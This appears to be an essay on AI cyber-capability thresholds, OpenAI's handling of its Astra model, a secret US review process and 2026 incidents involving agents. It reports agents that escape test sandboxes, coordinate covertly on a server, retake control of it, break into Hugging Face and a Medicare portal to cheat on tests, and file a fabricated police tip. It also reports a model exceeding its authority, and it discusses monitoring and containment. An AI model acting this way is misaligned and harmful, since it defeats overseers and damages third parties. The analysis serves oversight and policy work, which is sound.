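Unlike Cheng's explanation, OpenAI's decisions about Astra referred to a threshold the company had already published. OpenAI published the first version of its policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December of that year. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two levels of cyber capability. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Hardened" targets are systems with strong defences.

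| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Strong security during development, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard |

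The framework also has an internal Safety Advisory Group review the test results and recommend what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. These rules are public, whereas a US executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold.

But OpenAI had only described examples of safeguards for High and had not yet written the standard for Critical. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Because the framework was public, critics could look for weaknesses like this. A commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the cyber definition of High vague and the threshold for Critical extremely high. It also said OpenAI had not made clear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse had to provide.

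OpenAI prepared for High with some care. Before any model reached that level, the company said it was planning as though each new model could. It first released a model that it treated as High in February 2026. Astra reached Critical about seven months later, when the framework still didn't include the Critical standard.

### Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was the first warning. It appeared on 7 August, the day after the company concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions whenever the model worked as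 an agent, able to take actions and not just answer questions.

OpenAI also voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing down one of its models over cyber concerns.

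On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI used the pause to secure the systems where it trains and tests all its advanced models. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, as did many Astra workloads it had not yet moved to more secure systems.

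The same post contains a small contingency plan. If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company published these details without explaining how a model might avoid detection. It also disclosed that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it checked, which helps other developers judge whether they could afford something similar.

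OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after new safety requirements were in place. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began two days later.

The standard version of Astra refuses advanced cyber tasks, including requests to create proof-of-concept exploits (eWeek, *GPT-6 Astra*). Such an exploit shows that a flaw is real, which defenders may need to know before deciding what to fix first. OpenAI therefore planned a more permissive version, Daybreak Blue, for vetted defenders, starting with a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of these requests and Daybreak Blue completed 92 per cent. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity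 (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

OpenAI kept the framework's main promise by delaying work and adding safeguards before releasing the model. It also acted on 7 August without waiting for proof, much as Karnofsky had recommended. Because OpenAI had published the rule more than a year earlier, people could tell what "Critical" meant and what was supposed to follow.

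OpenAI's response matched the framework's wording less well. The framework calls for a halt to "further development" until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. In August the company paused only the activities that did not meet its new requirements, and some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the halt applied only once it had decided that Astra was Critical, and that by then it had specified the necessary protections. But under that reading, OpenAI controls when the halt begins, because it decides when to classify a model as Critical.

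OpenAI had also expected to write the standard before needing it. On 18 August, 11 days after the first warning, it was still describing changes to the framework as future work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI was therefore designing its strictest safeguards when it already had a possibly Critical model. Confidentiality would not have helped with this. If anything, OpenAI should have published a draft standard in 2025, when outside experts had time to criticise it and no product release depended on it.

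*Path to Astra* explains that the safeguards must prevent both misuse by criminals and harmful actions the model takes on its own, and gives test results for each. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But readers can't tell from these results what score would have been too low for release. Under the framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

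### What outsiders could check

The first warning gave almost no evidence for its conclusion. OpenAI published some test results on 1 September and many more two days later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The main support for the Critical finding came from long tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the usual research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Astra broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

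OpenAI withheld the names of these products, the detailed set-up and the workings of the exploits because some systems might still be unpatched. It told the maintainers what it had found. This is coordinated disclosure again, and readers need little of the withheld information to assess the threshold decision. OpenAI also kept a fuller internal report on its safeguards and left information that could help attackers out of the public summary. Outsiders will find this omission harder to assess, since the missing details might include weaknesses that would change their view.

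Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation. Irregular's own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports the biggest improvement on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges using real software and hardware. The table combines these results with those from one of OpenAI's internal tests.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
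| FrontierCyber, "Elite" challenges | Irregular | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, long attack scenarios solved at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench, software resembling OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which casts some doubt on the Critical finding. The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's detailed account of its own expert tests covers only a browser and an operating system. A strict reader could conclude that Astra had not quite met the definition. OpenAI says it considers all the evidence together, and here it chose caution at some commercial cost. The same discretion would allow a less careful company to decide that a similar model fell just short. Outsiders can at least dispute such a judgement in this case, because OpenAI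 published both the definition and the unfavourable result.

Outside tests also complicated OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. OpenAI had built its own test, inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models a very hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings.

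On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release began, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach victims through software or services they depend on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI's test had not shown this weakness, but the two results are compatible because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. Public scrutiny improved what people knew about Astra, but too late to inform the decision to release it.

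### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a similar reason. On the same day as AISI's report, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story that OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but that in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The public learned the outcome and the general reason from the press, whereas in August OpenAI itself had announced its doubts about Astra within a day and named the published threshold concerned.

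The decision is consistent with the framework, which requires protection against a model's own harmful actions as well as misuse. But the Critical threshold is defined by a model's capabilities, and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it tended to exceed its authority. The framework sets no comparable public limit on how often a model may do this before OpenAI must hold it back. To judge whether OpenAI stopped at the right point, outsiders would need the failure rate and the standard it applied. OpenAI could publish both without describing any method of attack.

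## A classified threshold in US federal policy

Unlike OpenAI, the US government keeps its threshold for AI cyber capability secret. It comes from an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as a response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models.

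### What the order sets up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to create a test and a voluntary procedure for using it. The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model qualifies.

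Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and the public may wait longer. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft called for 90 days, and an unsigned one would have made the review mandatory. The signed order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

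The order makes public one of the five parts of a plan, the authority (the NSA director), and some of another, the response (early access for officials and defenders). It keeps the evidence secret. It is less clear whether the trigger also has to be secret. The order applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process, and it lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers. Officials could probably have published a description of the threshold without breaching the order.

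Because the order itself is public, anyone can look for gaps in it. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could automate AI research would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release, so a company that used a powerful model only in-house, as Kokotajlo fears, would never trigger it. Even with a planned release, if capability were doubling every month, as in the earlier example of a sudden jump, the developer could have a model twice as capable by the time officials finished.

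### What has come out since

The agencies finished the framework for this procedure by their deadline of 1 August. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). On 4 August, officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only companies taking part would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

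Some details leaked the same day. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art". The closed-source requirement excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd for a security measure, since users can remove an open model's safeguards. Officials may have had a good reason for the exclusion, but critics could question it only because the criteria leaked.

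Most of the official information comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. The government soon sent 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus found almost nothing in them except redactions and the names of two officials.

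The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found under a narrower version of the request. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits, summarises the letter and its index, which describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November. In early December, the letter still appeared to be the latest official statement, and neither the framework nor the threshold was public.

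The index does show that officials have used the process. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI labs naming trusted partners whom officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished. This fits *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), in which AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy writes that the review ran informally in June and July without published criteria, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a restricted two-week rollout during that time.

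Astra went through the review too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted the model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that Astra met OpenAI's threshold but not whether it met the government's.

| Subject | What official documents show | What comes only from the press or commentators |
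|---|---|---|
| The June order | Full text | Contents of earlier drafts |
| The framework | Title, length (seven pages) and date (31 July) | Definition of a covered model; exclusion of open models |
| The tests and threshold | That agencies must create them, and that the NSA director decides | Nothing specific about the tests or the threshold |
| Trusted partners | Number and dates of the messages naming them | De Mooy's figure of roughly 100 approved organisations |
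| Astra's review | Nothing | Altman's statement that it took place |

The public also lost a source of information about AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, had tested models and published its findings. About a week after Trump signed the order, people familiar with the matter said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI kept testing models internally. The UK's AISI continued to publish results on the same companies' models throughout this period.

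### Whether the tests need to be secret

In its letter, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites a law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and the privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice. None of these grounds explains how a reader of the framework could do harm. There are three main arguments for secrecy, and each has to be checked separately for the test questions, the scores and the threshold.

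One argument for classifying the test questions is that developers might train their models on published ones, as may have happened by accident with Astra and ExploitBench. The problem is worse for a threshold test, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and look safe while remaining able to attack other targets. Testers should therefore keep the questions from developers, but they can do so without classifying them, as AI researchers routinely do. Classification would also exclude researchers without security clearances, many of whom could notice that a test was badly designed.

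Someone might also learn from the questions how to attack a real system. For example, a realistic test might require a model to break into a widely used browser through a flaw its maker hasn't fixed. Critics of the framework mostly accept this argument. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* agrees that officials should hide anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but argues that the restrictions should be narrow. For many questions, the secrecy could end once users have installed a fix, as it does in coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

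The best argument for classification is that it protects the government's own abilities. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but notes that a secret test stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The NSA might also base test questions on flaws it uses for its own spying, or on the methods of its best hackers, and publishing those questions would reveal the flaws and methods. This secrecy has no natural end date, because an undiscovered flaw can stay useful for years.

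These are good reasons to hide the questions, but a total score reveals much less. AISI's published results for Mythos Preview, for instance, exposed no real system. Some details could still be dangerous. If officials reported that a model had defeated one named product and failed against four others, attackers would know which product to target first. A comparison with the NSA's own staff would reveal how skilled those staff are. The government could leave out these details and publish only the total. It could also wait until the developer releases the model, since an earlier announcement might reveal an unfinished product and push the developer's rivals to go faster.

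The case for hiding the threshold is the weakest. A description such as "can take over a defended company network without human help" doesn't teach anyone how to do it, and OpenAI's similar definition has been public since 2025. Publishing the threshold would reveal the NSA's abilities only if officials had defined it by comparison with them. Developers that want to avoid review have little reason to aim just below a published threshold, because the review is voluntary and they can decline to take part. Such gaming would be a real concern if the review were mandatory.

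De Mooy points out that the US government has long separated thresholds from methods in its export controls. It publishes limits such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know which rules apply to them, but keeps its methods for assessing products classified. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can count the bits in its own encryption key but can't measure its model's score on a test it has never seen. A published threshold of 60 per cent on a classified test would therefore be of little use to it.

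A useful public threshold would describe the capability in words and perhaps add a measure companies can apply themselves. Earlier rules used the amount of computing in a training run, typically 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy thinks this works as a first screen but not as a definition of risk, because further training that takes little computing can make a model much more capable after the main run. This weakness is especially serious for sudden jumps, which might come from a new training method rather than a larger run. A published cutoff score on a public cyber test would catch some of these cases, though models may have already seen the questions.

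Keeping the threshold secret also makes it hard to publish decisions about which models are covered. After several announcements, outsiders could compare the models' results on public tests and estimate roughly where the threshold was. To prevent this, officials would have to keep their decisions secret too, so the public would not learn that a model had crossed the threshold. This would withhold too much from the public, because the threshold is the part of the test that least needs protection.

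### Planning and accountability

A company can't plan for the threshold if it doesn't know where it is. The order partly addresses this by letting a developer ask whether a model is covered before finishing it. But the answer covers only one model and may come only a few weeks before launch, and the company may have needed to hire security staff or choose trusted partners months earlier. De Mooy thinks developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model.

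The problem is worse for companies outside the process. Fortune (2026) reported two days after the White House meeting that much of the industry does not know which models are covered, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. A small company might learn only late in development that its model interests the NSA. OpenAI and Anthropic can at least discuss the framework with the people who wrote it, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the safety of their models.

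Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place, according to CBS News. The public therefore can't tell whether a model passed the NSA's tests or officials decided not to designate it despite results showing it was dangerous. The same secrecy could hide unfair treatment of a company that officials dislike. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization", as Tom's Hardware reported. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology.

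There is no public evidence that officials have misused the review, but they also can't show that they have used it fairly, because nobody can compare their decisions with a published standard.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further and claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order gives the executive branch no such power, and Protect Democracy has an interest in making the stakes of its lawsuit sound high. Still, companies may feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. De Mooy reports that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer. A company that remembers this might reluctantly submit its next model.

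The order also provides little other oversight. Hickok notes that it doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes on Congress's behalf. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She also wants it to give prompt public notice, with a reason, whenever a review leads to restrictions, and to let a developer release its model if the review period ends without a decision. The government could do all of this without revealing any test questions.

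### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents (STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026)), so the name doesn't mean that the group deals only with AI far beyond human ability. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

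Trump's announcement is public, but the details of the charter came from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the summary in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the task force will review AI risks and the existing ways of reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". This is closer to contingency planning than the June order, which deals mainly with what happens before a release. But a plan that relies only on existing powers may not be enough for a sudden jump. If no agency can currently order a company to stop a dangerous training run, the task force would have to recommend new legislation, and it is unclear whether the charter allows for that.

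Clayton said the task force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the federal government should play. Counting from the announcement, the deadline would be 1 February 2027, so the report was not yet due in early December. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the report will be made public. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its leader runs the intelligence agencies, which are used to working in secret. But the groups the task force plans to consult can't comment usefully on an emergency plan unless they know roughly what would trigger it and who would be in charge.

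## The agent incidents of 2026 and the federal incident protocol

The NSA keeps its threshold for AI models secret, but on 16 October 2026 it issued a public federal plan with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells developers how to prepare for AI agents that break out of their tests, how to stop them and whom to inform. Several developers had already had such incidents and had mostly improvised their responses. The organisations their agents had broken into waited days to months for an explanation.

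### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release.

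The table shows who knew what at each stage. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave messages for one another on an internal server and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to agents in a cyber test, and on-call staff let the test continue | The staff who investigated |
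| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server, and takes it offline | Incident responders, whose leaders don't realise what the messages mean |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, though nobody yet knows whose agents they were |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare stolen credentials | Both companies |
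| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent groups publish detailed reports | The public |

Until 20 July, the main problem was poor communication inside OpenAI. The staff who investigated on 27 June knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders in charge of the next response, on 5 July, did not grasp how significant this was. OpenAI took the server offline that day and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. A rule about whom to tell when agents bypass a control could have helped, even if OpenAI had kept the rule private.

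Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the attack ended. The company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the break-in, and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement. It waited to publish only until it had closed the flaws the attacker used, while it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

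Hugging Face also disclosed a weakness in its own response. When it asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the commands looked like hacking. It had to run an open model on its own computers instead, and it advised other defenders to have one ready before an incident. An attacker could learn from this that some victims will lose time, but defenders can fix the problem only if they know about it. Five days later, OpenAI said it had brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models.

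OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face the same day, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI acted about as quickly as it could once it had made the connection, telling the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

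OpenAI held back the technical details for another five weeks while it investigated and worked with the maker of the server software, which other companies also use, to fix the flaws. These are the usual reasons for delay, and OpenAI published dated updates in the meantime. But the updates left out an important incident. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that no model planned for release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The technical report adds that on 19 July a different research model, from the same family as Astra, had regained control of OpenAI's own server. OpenAI stresses that this model's later training differed from Astra's and that it was not meant for release either. Both statements can be true, but anyone deciding how far to trust Astra would have wanted to know about the related model's behaviour, which OpenAI disclosed eight days before Astra's release began.

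The independent reviewers were METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but excludes the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and OpenAI's own response after 19 July. OpenAI described these events itself and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Outside judgement would have been particularly valuable on the missed warnings, because they concern OpenAI's own conduct, which it has the most reason to judge leniently.

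### How long it took to stop

After a new alert, OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models responsible. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. It also delayed its most advanced training runs, including those covered by the two-week pause it announced in August.

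Some of this time was spent preserving evidence and rebuilding systems. Still, a company that owned both the models and the computers needed six days to stop the main model completely and ten to find the last known version. A plan for a sudden capability jump can't assume that a decision to stop takes effect immediately.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, published on 18 August, would probably have changed what happened in June. The rule calls for a pause when staff confirm that the activity is real. The staff on duty on 27 June had confirmed this but let the activity continue. Anyone can make this comparison because OpenAI has published both the rule and the chronology.

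### The Medicare portal and other late notices

OpenAI took much longer to inform the Australian government about another incident. On 18 June, OpenAI agents gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the delay from access to notification at 84 days.

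These 84 days consist of two delays with different causes. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the access, depending on when in August it did so, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. When OpenAI wrote on 28 July that its review to date had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, it had not yet noticed that its agents had been inside a government health portal.

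A disclosure rule could have shortened the second delay. TechRadar gives no reason for it, though OpenAI may have needed some of that time to confirm that its agents were responsible and to work out what they had seen. If the portal had a flaw, Services Australia could not begin repairs until it knew. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, before it was sure that its agents had carried out the attack. It could have sent Services Australia a similarly tentative warning.

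Late notice can also make an incident impossible to investigate. In the TechRadar opinion piece, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company that sells help with such investigations, points out that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, it had six days to copy its records of 18 June before they disappeared.

Other developers were also slow to detect incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the police could have wasted time on the tip during that time.

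Anthropic and Google had used the same evaluation contractor, but they disclosed their incidents at different times. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. It mainly blamed operational failures. A misunderstanding with the contractor had left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Google confirmed around September that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The delay of roughly four months could reflect a slow investigation or a slow announcement, which deserve different judgements. Either way, Anthropic's announcement gave Google a specific reason to check its own tests with that contractor. The contractor could also have warned all its customers privately on the same day without exposing anything to attackers.

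The public may still not know about most incidents. TechRadar counts roughly 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached someone outside the company. The article's writer has his own tally, which suggests more than 80, but he doesn't list the incidents, so readers can't check it.

### What the Key Practices contain

The federal document is marked TLP:CLEAR, the Traffic Light Protocol label for documents that anyone may share without restriction, whereas TLP:AMBER limits a document to people who need it. The agencies also took outside advice. MeriTalk reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society joined an earlier NIST workshop on AI incidents, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that members of a NIST consortium commented on the practices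 themselves. The framework for reviewing new models, which the NSA also helps to run, had no comparable public discussion.

The document defines two kinds of event. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and so gets round the rules or security measures its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that stops short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. ("SI" is the government's new term for AI.)

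These definitions would have helped OpenAI months earlier. An agent's failed attempt on 8 May to break through the internal server and reach the internet was a near-miss. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, which was a control incident more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Without an agreed name for such events, staff had to decide each time whether they had seen a technical nuisance or something to report to their leaders.

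The definition is less clear in other cases. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the document treats its actions as instructed, so this isn't a control incident. TechRadar calls this a blind spot, since the victim suffers the same damage. But the developer and the victim can treat it as an ordinary cyberattack, for which procedures already exist. Anthropic's tests are harder to classify. If an operator tells an agent to attack a simulated company and the target turns out to be real, the agent was still instructed to attack. But the document also mentions agents exploiting a "misconfiguration introduced by human error" as a possible control incident.

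The ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The containment advice is mostly to give agents as little access as possible, watch them closely and be able to stop them fast. Companies should also hold drills that cover reporting as well as the technical response, and give outsiders a way to report suspicious behaviour by the companies' agents.

To recover from an incident, a company should check that its strengthened controls would have caught it, for example by replaying the agent's actions. It should also write an after-action report on what happened and what to change. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that training or testing should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have been hard to justify under these practices, because its leaders did not yet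 understand how the agents had been communicating.

Each company should also score the severity of its incidents and near-misses. The agencies leave the scoring details to future work, but say some practices may apply only to sufficiently serious incidents. For now, a developer can rate its own incident as minor and conclude that it has less to do. OpenAI has similar discretion when it decides whether a model has reached Critical.

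### Whom to tell, and how much

The reporting practices list the affected parties first, then the government, then the public. According to National Law Review's more detailed summary, reporting should happen throughout an incident, so a developer need not finish investigating before telling anyone.

| Who should hear | What the developer should share |
|---|---|
| Owners of systems that agents broke into or used, even if they were not the final target | Notice of the incident, with timelines and transcripts for their security staff |
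| US government | Reports that the law requires, then voluntary details of incidents and near-misses for NIST's AI centre and the NSA |
| Public | Details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The people who can limit the damage get the most detail. Publishing a transcript that shows how an agent entered a health portal would be dangerous until the flaw was fixed, but Services Australia would need the transcript to find and fix it. The public could learn within days that an agent had entered the portal, and learn how it got in after the repair.

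In the Medicare case, following the practices would have meant that OpenAI told Services Australia about the access soon after discovering it in August, before it knew everything. Services Australia is part of a government, but OpenAI would have notified it as an affected party, because the practice on notifying government covers American agencies. OpenAI would then have reported to those American agencies whatever the law required, and perhaps explained why the agents had behaved as they did. It could have made a short public statement once Services Australia had secured the portal.

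The National Law Review's summary of the practice on notifying affected parties gives no deadline in days. OpenAI might therefore be able to defend a ten-day wait if it could show what it was checking. A forty-day wait would be much harder to defend, since the agency's logs might be disappearing. A fixed deadline for a first warning, with more time for the full account, would settle such cases. Some laws already set deadlines for reporting to governments.

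The practices could not have helped Services Australia during the weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident. Their advice on monitoring might have led to earlier detection, depending on how well a company carried it out. A developer that does not look carefully for incidents will have less to disclose, and outsiders may mistake its silence for a good safety record.

Information sent to the government may not reach the public. In June, officials reportedly told NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. If the centre also withholds incident reports, the public will depend on what developers choose to announce. It could publish anonymous annual totals of incidents by type and severity without revealing anyone's weaknesses.

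Lawyers may add to the secrecy. The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, advises companies to consider having counsel direct investigations and after-action reports, which can protect the findings from disclosure in court. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate in support of OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI still published a long report, so a company can use this arrangement and make its findings public. But any secrecy meant to protect a company from lawsuits does nothing to prevent the next incident.

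### Keeping details from the agents

The Hugging Face case suggests that a developer may also need to withhold information from the AI agents themselves. Once online, some of OpenAI's agents found the public paper and code for the test they were taking. The public version also checked how a model had obtained its answer, so they inferred that a correct answer might not be enough. Many agents already had the answers by cheating, and in many cases this reasoning led them to keep attacking Hugging Face. Continuing gained them nothing because OpenAI's internal version did not make that check.

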